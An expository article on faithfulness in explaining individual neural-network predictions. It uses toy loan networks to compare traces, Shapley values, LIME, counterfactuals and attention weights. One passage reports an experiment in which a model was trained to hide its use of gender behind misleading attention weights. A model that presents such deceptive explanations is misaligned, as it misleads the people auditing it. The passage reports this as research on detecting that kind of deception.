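# What counts as a faithful explanation of a neural network's individual prediction

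## A classifier, one prediction, and the kinds of explanation offered for it

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of several classes. A bank may use one to decide which loan applications to grant, and a hospital may use one to sort scans into benign and malignant. Many classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers, often millions of them, that an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of past examples. Because nobody writes the rules down, when a network refuses a loan application, its output doesn't include a reason. The applicant, the bank's staff and sometimes a court will want one.

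Researchers have devised dozens of methods for giving that reason, and their answers often conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that rate the parts of an input by importance, cites a comparison of six such methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Such disagreement raises the question of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the way the model arrived at its prediction.

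### From an input to a class

An input reaches a network as a list of numbers, its features. The building block of the network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's the weights, b the bias and φ the fixed function. A very common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) gives the example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.87, which max(0, z) leaves unchanged.

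Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its inputs. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Grosse's lecture notes, *Multilayer Perceptrons*, explain that the name comes from not knowing ahead of time what those units should compute, which has to be discovered in training. Stacking layers is useful because φ is nonlinear. Otherwise, any stack would be equivalent to a single layer.

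The last layer produces a score, or logit, for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In a six-class example from Jurafsky and Martin, the highest score, 3.2, becomes a probability of 0.74, and the second highest, 1.2, becomes 0.10. With two classes, one score and a threshold are enough. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup for loan decisions, where an applicant receives the loan if the score reaches the threshold and is refused otherwise.

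### Two loan networks

Real networks are too large to follow by hand, so two tiny ones will stand in for the bank's. Each takes two yes-or-no facts about an applicant. A is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, and B is 1 if the applicant has high debt; otherwise they are 0. Both networks have the same hidden layer of two units:

u1 = max(0, A + B)

u2 = max(0, A + B − 1)

The activation of u1 is the number of marks against the applicant. The activation of u2 is the number of marks beyond the first, so it is above 0 only when both marks are present. This pair of units is a standard teaching example. Jurafsky and Martin use it in a network that computes "one or the other but not both", a function that no single unit of the simplest kind can compute.

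The two loan networks differ only in their output weights. The "either" network's refusal score is u1 − u2. The "both" network gives u1 a weight of 0, so its refusal score is just u2. A score of 1 means refusal and 0 means approval.

| A (missed payment) | B (high debt) | u1 | u2 | "Either" score, u1 − u2 | "Either" decision | "Both" score, u2 | "Both" decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
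| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | grant | 0 | grant |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse | 0 | grant |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse | 0 | grant |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | refuse | 1 | refuse |

The two networks' outputs differ only for applicants with a single mark. They give an applicant with both marks the same score and refuse them. For each network, a row of the table and the sums behind it form the trace of one prediction, a record of every activation and operation by which the network turned that input into its output.

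### Three questions in one "why"

Suppose the "either" network refuses a woman who missed a payment but has little debt. If she asks why, she may want an explanation of this one output, which is that her score is 1 because of the missed payment and would be 0 without it. An auditor who asks why may want to know how the network works in general, which is that it refuses everyone with at least one mark. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of explanation methods for language models, calls the first kind of explanation local and the second global. With two yes-or-no features, the global explanation fits in a table of four rows, but with thirty it would take more than a billion.

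An explanation that is correct for one prediction may not hold for the whole model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a feature can be important globally but not in a particular case, and vice versa. High debt has a large effect on the "either" network's decisions overall, since it is enough by itself for a refusal, but it makes no difference for an applicant who has already missed a payment.

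The third question is about the world, namely why the patient is ill or why the borrower will default. People easily confuse it with questions about the model, because an explanation of a prediction and an explanation of an illness can use the same words. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. This explains the prediction but not the illness, since flu causes the sneezing. They also mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. If a model relied on the ID number, citing it would correctly explain the model's output but would not explain anyone's disease.

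*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) makes the same distinction with a human example. If someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust, whether or not Capricorns are trustworthy.

### The forms an explanation can take

The examples that follow concern an applicant with both marks, A = 1 and B = 1, whom both networks refuse.

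A rationale is a part of the input put forward as the basis of the prediction, such as a few words of a text, a patch of a scan or, for this applicant, the missed payment. Running the network on the rationale alone requires substitute values for the other features, because the network still needs a number for every feature. These values usually come from a reference input, a set of values that stand for "feature absent". In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define the operation as keeping the values of the features in the chosen subset and returning the others to their reference values. With a clean record (A = 0, B = 0) as the reference, keeping only the missed payment gives the input A = 1, B = 0. As alternative references, Sarpong and Commey list the population average, a random draw from the training data and, for images, a blurred copy of the picture.

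An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that says how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The best-known recipe for the numbers is the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Start from the reference input and switch the features to the applicant's actual values one at a time, noting how much the score moves at each switch. Then do it again in every other possible order. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all the orders:

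φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

In this formula, n is the number of features, R runs over the n! orders of the features, S_R is the set of features that come before feature i in order R, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have their actual values. The loan networks have two features and so only two orders, which makes the contributions quick to calculate. The table gives them for the applicant with both marks, using the clean record as the reference.

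| Order | "Either": A adds | "Either": B adds | "Both": A adds | "Both": B adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

In each network the two values add up to 1, the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. Changing the reference changes the values. If the reference is someone who has missed a payment but doesn't have high debt, both features get 0 in the "either" network, while in the "both" network the missed payment gets 0 and the debt gets 1.

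The method owes much of its popularity to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which named it SHAP. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only the Shapley value has all three of these properties: the numbers sum to the model's output (counting a base value for the case where no feature is known), a missing feature gets 0, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Exact Shapley values can take a lot of computation. Ten features have 3,628,800 possible orders, so practical programs estimate the average over orders or exploit the model's structure.

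How to treat the absent features depends on whether the question is about the model or about the world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two rules for this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* The first fills in absent features without regard to the known ones, which breaks any correlation between them. The second keeps the correlations in the data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Under the first rule, body mass index got an attribution of zero. Under the second, it got a share of the credit because it correlates with features that the model did use.

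Each rule did better in one of their two further tests. On data from a peer-to-peer lender, they reset applicants' features to the average one by one, in the order given by each rule's attributions, and the predicted odds of default fell far more under the rule that breaks correlations. On gene measurements from leukaemia patients, the aim was to find the 40 genes used to simulate a drug response, and the rule that keeps correlations found more of them. The models were linear and the drug response was simulated, so the tests show the difference under simplified conditions. Still, an applicant asking about the bank's model and a biologist asking about cancer have reason to want different attributions from the same formula.

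A counterfactual input is a version of the case, preferably changed as little as possible, that would have received a different output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who is told that the loan was refused at an income of £30,000 but would have been granted at £45,000. In the "both" network, the applicant with two marks has two smallest counterfactuals, one without the missed payment and one without the high debt. The "either" network would grant this applicant the loan only if both marks were removed.

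Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A complicated model needs a stand-in, a simpler model that imitates it and that a person can read. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, builds a stand-in that applies near a single case. It makes many altered copies of the input by dropping features at random, runs the original model on each copy, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original input. Near the applicant with both marks, the stand-in for the "both" network is A + B − 1. This formula gives the right score for this applicant and for anyone who differs in one fact, but for a clean record it gives −1 where the network gives 0. Stand-ins and attributions can overlap. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) treats the coefficients of such a linear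 formula as an attribution.

A circuit is a subset of the network's internal parts and connections that a researcher claims produces a particular behaviour. In the "both" network, u2, its two incoming connections and its one outgoing connection form a circuit for refusal.

A self-explanation is a language model's written account of why it gave an answer. The loan networks can't produce one because they don't output text. A chatbot that reads the same file and recommends refusal might add that the missed payment was the reason. The model generates that explanation in the same way as the recommendation.

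Most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that they are produced after the fact for a model that was not built to explain itself. Shapley values, counterfactual inputs and LIME's stand-ins belong here, and so do circuits, which researchers look for in a finished network. Producing a counterfactual or a LIME stand-in requires only the ability to feed in inputs and read off outputs, whereas finding a circuit requires access to the weights and activations. Rationales can be post-hoc or not, since some models select a rationale first and predict from it. Whether a self-explanation is post-hoc depends on when the system writes it. Lyu and colleagues distinguish systems that predict and then explain, systems that write the explanation first and base the prediction on it, and systems that produce the two together.

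## Why a list of active units does not explain a prediction

For the loan applicant with both marks (A = 1, B = 1), the list of hidden activations has only two entries, u1 = 2 and u2 = 1. A real network's full trace has thousands or millions of numbers. Giving someone the full trace can seem like the most honest way to answer "why", because it leaves nothing out.

### The case for the trace

Unlike rationales, attributions and stand-ins, a full trace of a network's computation doesn't simplify what the network did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the trace of a network f on an input x its "straightforward explanation". It exists for every network and every input. If the output is y, the trace is also a formal proof that f(x) = y, so someone who doubts the output can check it line by line. An explanation could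 hardly represent the computation more accurately.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi still think it is seldom a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) argue that one could in principle write out a language model as one giant mathematical function, but that this alone would be "useless" for explaining what the model does in a specific context.

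They link the point to an error they named the "Redescription Fallacy" in the first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They first used the term for critics who argue that a system can't model some mental capacity because its operations are merely linear algebra or next-word prediction. By that reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers striking strings. The critic infers from a low-level description that something at a higher level is missing, while someone who defends the trace as an explanation expects the low-level description to explain what happens at the higher level. Both treat a redescription of the system as if it settled a question about causes.

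### The argument against it

The case against the list of active units can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. An explanation of a prediction identifies what made a difference to it.
2. It shows what the output would have been if things had been otherwise.
3. It is shorter than the record of what happened.
4. It uses terms that the person asking can grasp.
5. A list of active units does none of these things.

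The demands for difference-makers and for alternatives come from the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation, which Millière and Buckner adopt. On this theory, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. A causal claim therefore concerns at least two situations, the actual one and an altered one, and a list of activations covers only the actual one.

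Ayonrinde and Jaburi base the demand for brevity on a link between understanding and compression, which they take from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. On this view, someone understands a series of observations if they have something shorter from which they could reproduce the series or predict how it continues. For a pendulum, an equation and a starting position can replace an endless table of positions. Compression isn't enough by itself, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. The demand for familiar terms reflects Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts the hearer already has.

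These premises are not equally secure. Some true explanations are long, and a listener may fail to understand a good explanation because they lack the background knowledge. The loan networks avoid both complications, because their list has only two numbers and anyone can learn what they mean in a minute. If the list still fails to explain the prediction, the reason must be something other than its length or difficulty.

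### The same activations in two networks

With A = B = 1, both networks have activations (2, 1) and refuse the loan. Removing the high debt changes the activations to (1, 0) in both networks, but the "either" network still refuses while the "both" network grants the loan. So (2, 1) alone isn't enough to tell whether paying off the debt would have changed the decision.

An obvious repair is to list what each unit contributed to the score, which is its activation multiplied by its output weight.

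| Network | Contribution of u1 | Contribution of u2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Either" | 1 × 2 = +2 | −1 × 1 = −1 | 1 |
| "Both" | 0 × 2 = 0 | 1 × 1 = +1 | 1 |

The contributions are an improvement because they distinguish the networks and show that u1 had no effect on the "both" network's score. But they still don't show which facts about the applicant mattered. The −1 is even misleading, because it suggests that something counted in the applicant's favour, when u2 is active only because there is a second mark against them.

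The contributions also don't determine what would have happened without the debt. A third network could be identical to the "both" network except that u2 = max(0, A), which ignores debt. For the same applicant, it would have the same activations (2, 1), contributions (0 and +1) and verdict. Without the debt, this network would still refuse the loan, but the "both" network would grant it.

Adding the weights that lead into each unit supplies the missing information and turns the list into the full trace. Anyone with the weights can run the network again with B = 0 and see what happens. But the answer comes from comparing the two runs, and the trace of the first run does not include the second.

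### Deduction without explanation

Philosophers of science have faced a similar problem. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the deductive-nomological model, in which explaining an event means deducing it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of deducing Mars's future position from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and Mars's present position and velocity. Hempel thought such a deduction gives understanding because it shows that the event "was to be expected".

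A list of activations fails Hempel's standard because it contains nothing like a law. A full trace would count as an explanation if Hempel's model were right. The network's formulas hold for every input, so they can serve as laws. The applicant's two marks are the particular circumstances, and the refusal follows with certainty from the formulas and the marks.

Two famous counterexamples suggest that the model counts some deductions as explanations when they aren't. In one, you can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, the position of the sun and the laws of optics, and this explains the shadow's length. You can just as validly deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The same backward deduction is possible in the loan networks. Since A and B can only be 0 or 1, u1 = 2 implies that the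 applicant missed a payment and has high debt, but it explains neither.

The other counterexample, which Henry Kyburg and Wesley Salmon developed, is about irrelevant premises. Someone makes magical gestures over a spoonful of salt and puts it in water. All salt "hexed" like this dissolves in water, so this salt dissolves. The deduction is valid and its premises are true, but the hex didn't cause the salt to dissolve. In the "both" network, u1 = 2 is like the hex. It appears in the record of the refusal, but its output weight is 0, so changing its value would not have changed the output.

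*Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel's later account of his model of explanation, excludes other uses of the word "explain", such as explaining how to bake a Sacher torte. This doesn't exempt the trace from the model's requirements, because an applicant who asks about a refusal wants to know why something happened, and the model was meant for that kind of question.

The applicant probably also has an alternative in mind. Philosophers including Bas van Fraassen and Peter Lipton have argued that many why-questions really have the form "why P rather than Q?" On Lipton's account, a good answer cites a cause that was present in one case and had no counterpart in the other. Suppose the applicant's neighbour also has high debt but has never missed a payment. If the bank uses the "both" network, it lends to the neighbour, and the missed payment explains why it refused only the applicant. If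 it uses the "either" network, it refuses them both, so there is no difference to explain. The activations (2, 1) aren't enough to answer a contrastive question because they describe only one of the two people.

### Levels of description and the length of an explanation

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for analysing a machine that processes information. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns how it physically carries out those steps. At the computational level, the "both" network refuses people with two marks. At the algorithmic level, it counts the marks, subtracts one and refuses if anything is left. At the implementation level, it multiplies by particular weights on a particular chip. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the trace at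 the implementation level too, and remark that we already know essentially everything about a neural network at that level; we lack knowledge of the other two.

Large networks may not have short descriptions at the higher levels. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that training then gives it millions of weights. They write that they have a complete description of such networks, yet neither they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how the processing works. In their view, nobody has so far meaningfully understood such a system without a compact description of it.

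Lillicrap and Kording illustrate this with two games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in Go. Object recognition looked more like Go. As of 2019, researchers couldn't readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people couldn't make sense of even the compressed versions. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the reason lies in the world itself. Much of what people know about balloons, for instance, consists of separate facts (they are made of rubber or foil, and clowns hold them) that no general rule would generate.

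This is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will find a short explanation of everything an image classifier does, but a weaker reason to give up on explaining single predictions. A bank's network may be far too complicated to summarise even though its refusal of one applicant depends on only two facts. We have to find out case by case whether a short explanation of a prediction exists, and a trace of the network's computation isn't enough to tell us.

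### Labels for the units

If the list is hard to understand because its terms are unfamiliar, the natural remedy is to make it readable by naming what each unit stands for. A researcher collects the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, sees what they have in common and writes a label such as "fish scales".

Many units are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. A leading hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network encodes more patterns than it has units, so the patterns have to share units. The alternative is to interpret directions, which are weighted combinations of many units. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2024) compared the two in experiments that recruited 481 people. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or a direction and nine contrasting images, then had to pick which of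 two further images belonged with the first set. In the image classifier ResNet50, they were right 76.2% of the time for single units and 85.1% for directions that an algorithm had found. In VGG16, an older classifier, the figures were 77.1% and 81.5%.

Guessing would give 50%, so single units meant a good deal to the participants. The task may also have been too easy, because participants could sometimes succeed by recognizing the kind of object in the images, and the researchers only partly blocked that shortcut.

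Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about AlexNet, an early image classifier, in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*. The equation for a layer is the most complete explanation of it but is hard to read, while explanations of individual units are easier to read but less complete. They argue that units are both less complete and harder to interpret than principal components, which are directions in the space of activations. The first component is chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation from image to image, the second as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

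In one AlexNet layer, 42 principal components accounted for 80% of the variation, while 2,782 units were needed to account for the same share. Principal components are defined by how much variation they capture, so fewer were bound to be needed, but the size of the gap shows how widely the layer spreads its information across units. In a fairer test, Dey and colleagues deleted components or units, starting with those that varied most, and measured how much the network's accuracy fell. In most layers, deleting components did more damage. They also showed 22 people pairs of image sequences, one in its proper order along a component or unit and one shuffled, and asked which changed coherently. In every layer, people did better on average with components. The study used a small group and one old network, so it is weak evidence of how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

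Units may also not be the natural items to list. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) applied random rotations to the 256 units of an AlexNet layer, replacing them with mixtures of the units. Each rotated version has exactly the same power to tell classes apart. We can similarly rewrite the loan networks' hidden layer by replacing u1 and u2 with u1 − u2 and u2. The applicant's activations are then (1, 1) instead of (2, 1), and the output layer can compute the same verdicts from them.

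Recent work on language models is more favorable to individual units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 units were enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared units with the features of transcoders, which are simpler networks trained to imitate one layer of a model. In the later layers of the models they studied, features that closely matched a single unit typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. Features were better at picking out fine detail, such as particular two-word phrases. The best feature's strongest response was to the right phrase about 76% of the time, while the best unit's almost never was.

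Researchers have found that a unit's strongest activations tend to share one meaning, about as consistently as a learned feature's do, but that this consistency weakens across the unit's full range of activation. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) similarly reports that inputs that activate a unit weakly are often very different from those that activate it strongly. A unit's label usually comes from its strongest activations, so the label may be wrong for a prediction in which the unit is only moderately active.

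Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, allow for several meanings per unit by treating each unit as a reason for or against many statements, with a numerical strength for each. In a network that reads handwritten digits, for example, one unit has strength 2.36 as a reason for the statement that the image shows a 3. The strength is half the logarithm of the factor by which the unit's activations over a sample of inputs change the odds of the statement. When they changed units identified this way, the network's prediction often changed as expected.

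In the loan networks, however, neither plain labels nor strengths solve the original problem. Both units already have perfect labels, "number of marks" and "marks beyond the first", but the labelled list is identical for the two networks. If the four possible applicants are equally likely, Hornischer and Leitgeb's formula gives u1 a strength of 0.5 in favour of "this person missed a payment" and u2 a strength of about 0.31. These strengths are also the same in both networks, because the networks differ only in how they use the units afterwards.

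### Whether the fault lies with the reader

A defender of the trace can reply that people are blaming the explanation for their own limits, since a proof is still a proof when it is too long to follow. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) similarly counts the Linux source code as interpretable even though it might overwhelm a developer. Lillicrap and Kording allow that some trained networks may be intelligible only to superhuman minds.

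The strength of this reply depends partly on what an explanation is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* distinguishes a realist view, on which an explanation literally describes things that exist, from an epistemic view, on which it is a useful way of organising experience. A realist will have few objections to a trace, because the network did compute every number in it.

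The reply has some force against the demands for brevity and familiar terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves hold that the best explanation depends on what the hearer knows and wants to do. An engineer who suspects that a chip is multiplying wrongly needs the trace rather than a one-line reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture that humans could understand whatever is important in a network's behaviour, given good explanations, enough time and memory aids. They offer no argument for this conjecture, which they call Explanatory Optimism, and they admit that it would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that no human could grasp.

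The other two demands don't depend on the reader's abilities. Someone with a perfect memory and unlimited patience still can't tell from (2, 1) whether the debt mattered. Given the full trace, including the weights, they could find out by running the network again without the debt, but then they would be producing the explanation themselves. An applicant can't be expected to do that, so the bank would have to rerun the network and report the result.

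## Faithfulness, and how it differs from being convincing, correct or useful

Suppose the bank reruns its network and tells the applicant with both marks that it refused her because of her high debt and would have lent to her without it. That is true of the "both" network and false of the "either" network, so the explanation is faithful only to the first. It sounds just as reasonable for the second, and the applicant can't tell which network the bank used.

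### The definition and its history

Later papers usually follow Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, in defining a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. The idea is much older and appears in work on expert systems, programs that reasoned from explicitly stored knowledge and could already print reasons for their advice in the 1980s. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, listed "fidelity" as the first requirement, crediting Swartout's 1983 work. They wrote that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. To ensure this, the program should build its explanations from the same knowledge it used to solve the problem, because text written in advance by a programmer could become inaccurate when the program changed.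 A neural network has no such readable store of knowledge.

By 2020 researchers were using many words for roughly the same thing as faithfulness, including "fidelity", "descriptive accuracy" and "transparency". Jacovi and Goldberg trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 volume on mathematical logic, where a faithful interpretation is a kind of translation between formal theories. They credit the LIME paper by Ribeiro and colleagues with reinforcing the term.

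The definition leaves open what a model's "reasoning process" is. Lyu and colleagues found that researchers still had no consistent formal definition and often defined faithfulness by whatever test they were using. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, called the notion "rather vague" and proposed two precise requirements, which cover only attributions. The sign of the number assigned to a feature should match the direction in which raising the feature moves the output, and its size should match how much the output moves. Potyka and colleagues worked these requirements out for continuous features, such as income. If more income raises the output in one range and lowers it in another, a single number can be faithful only near the case being explained.

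### Convincing, correct and useful explanations

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to separate it from faithfulness. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody would find it convincing. If researchers instead asked people which features they would use themselves and presented the answer as the model's explanation, it would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

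An implausible explanation is hard to interpret. If a method attributes a film-review classifier's prediction to "the" and "a" rather than to "awesome", the method may be wrong, or the classifier may really rely on those words because of a chance pattern in its training data.

Explanations that are plausible but unfaithful are the most dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual reasons. In a 2020 experiment described by Lyu and colleagues, Pruthi and colleagues deliberately trained a model to give little attention to words such as "he" and "she" while still using gender in its predictions. Anyone who assumed the attention weights showed which words mattered would have wrongly thought the model was unbiased.

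More recent experiments also found that plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports on image classifiers that could exploit a shortcut. Some training methods made the classifiers' explanations more plausible but improved their fidelity less consistently. Another method made the classifiers more robust to changes in the shortcut but lowered the fidelity of their explanations.

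Faithfulness is also independent of whether the prediction is correct. Suppose the "both" network grants a loan to someone whose only mark is a missed payment, and the borrower defaults. "Granted because there was only one mark" is still a faithful explanation of the bad decision. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject tests that rely on correct answers supplied by people. Those answers reflect what people think the model should have done, so the test could penalise a faithful explanation of a mistake, even though developers need such explanations to find errors.

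An explanation can help people without being faithful. To show this, Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed basis for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they tend to accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones, and their own results improve. Yet the highlighted items had no special role in the predictions. The highlights help users judge when to trust the system, but a plain confidence score could do that without suggesting a false reason for the answer.

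Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, questions how much faithfulness to the inner computation matters when the aim is to justify a decision. People justify their decisions by citing beliefs and aims, and Zerilli argues that explanations of automated decisions can often work the same way. But Zerilli also requires that the explanation track the system's behaviour, which the random highlights would not do.

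### Three assumptions behind the tests

To test faithfulness, researchers need some way of telling when two reasoning processes are the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests relied on three assumptions, whose merits they left for others to debate:

1. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
2. On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
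3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently.

The loan networks provide counterexamples to all three. Against the first, one hidden unit is enough to compute the "either" score:

score = 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B)

In this network, every applicant's score starts at 1, and the single unit is active only for a clean record, when it lowers the score to 0. The original network instead counts the marks and subtracts any beyond the first. For the applicant with both marks, the original network's two units have activations of 2 and 1, while the single unit's activation is 0. The two networks give every applicant the same score but compute it differently. Lyu and colleagues make the same objection using sorting algorithms, which produce the same sorted list by different procedures.

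The first assumption is correct in one direction. Two models that used the same reasoning would make the same predictions, so an explanation that leads to different predictions from the model's must have got something wrong. But two models can also make the same predictions using different reasoning, so a method isn't unfaithful just because it explains them differently. A method that describes hidden units would have to explain the two versions of the "either" network differently to be faithful. Shapley values would be the same for both, because they depend only on inputs and outputs.

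Under the second assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Suppose the "either" network refuses two people, one with only a missed payment and one with both marks. Their files differ in a single fact and their scores are equal. But only the first person would get the loan without the missed payment, so a faithful method has to explain the two refusals differently.

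Lyu and colleagues imagine two photographs of cats that differ only in fur length. A classifier could recognise one cat by its body shape and the other by its ears. If an explanation changes between two nearly identical inputs, the explanation may be bad or the model may be unstable. Potyka and colleagues conclude that we should demand stable explanations only where the model is stable.

The third assumption supports the use of heat maps, which colour each word or pixel by its importance. If the two marks contributed independently, the refusal score would be the sum of one number for the missed payment and one for the debt. In the "either" network, each mark alone raises the score from 0 to 1, so two marks would give 2, but the actual score is 1. In the "both" network, each mark alone adds nothing, so two marks would give 0, but the actual score is again 1. Shapley values average over this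 dependence between the marks, so they can be ½ and ½ in the two networks even though the networks treat a single mark in opposite ways.

### The dispute over attention weights

A dispute in 2019 shows how much depends on these assumptions in practice. It concerned recurrent networks, then a standard kind of model for text. Such a network reads a text in order and produces a list of numbers, h, for each position. An attention mechanism gives each position a weight, α, with the weights adding up to 1, and the prediction depends on the weighted average:

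h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Many researchers took a large attention weight to mean that the word at that position was important to the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if this were true, attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

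For the first test, Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input word. The average rank correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47 in recurrent networks, depending on the dataset and class, and between 0.48 and 0.84 in simpler networks that process each word separately. They suggest that recurrence causes the difference. In a recurrent network, the numbers at each position can carry information from the whole text, so a weight on a position isn't a weight on one word.

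For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and held everything else fixed. In one film review, the network attended to the word "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Moving the attention to "was" left the probability at 0.01, and randomly shuffling the weights changed it by a median of only 0.006. For many texts, a search found very different weights that moved the output by no more than 0.01. Medical records that the network classified as showing diabetes were an exception, probably because a few telling words determined the prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" couldn't both be responsible for the prediction about the film review, so a heat map of attention was misleading.

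Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these alternative weights were artificial, because Jain and Wallace had found them separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention can provide an explanation without it being the only one. The "either" network supports this second point, because the missed payment and the debt were each enough for it to refuse the applicant with both marks. Finding a second good explanation therefore doesn't refute the first.

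They then ran their own experiments on two-class tasks. In one, they fixed all the attention weights at equal values to test whether the networks needed attention at all. They measured performance by F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On one set of news articles, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so it is unsurprising that changing the attention there has little effect. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

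In another experiment, they trained entire new networks, called adversaries, to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the attention was less extreme than in Jain and Wallace's examples. On the film reviews, the adversary's predicted probabilities differed from the original's by 0.014 on average. Its attention differed by 0.405, out of a possible maximum of about 0.69.

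Finally, they tested whether the weights were useful outside the network that had produced them. They built a simple network that looks at each word in isolation and imposed various attention weights on it. These were its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
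| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

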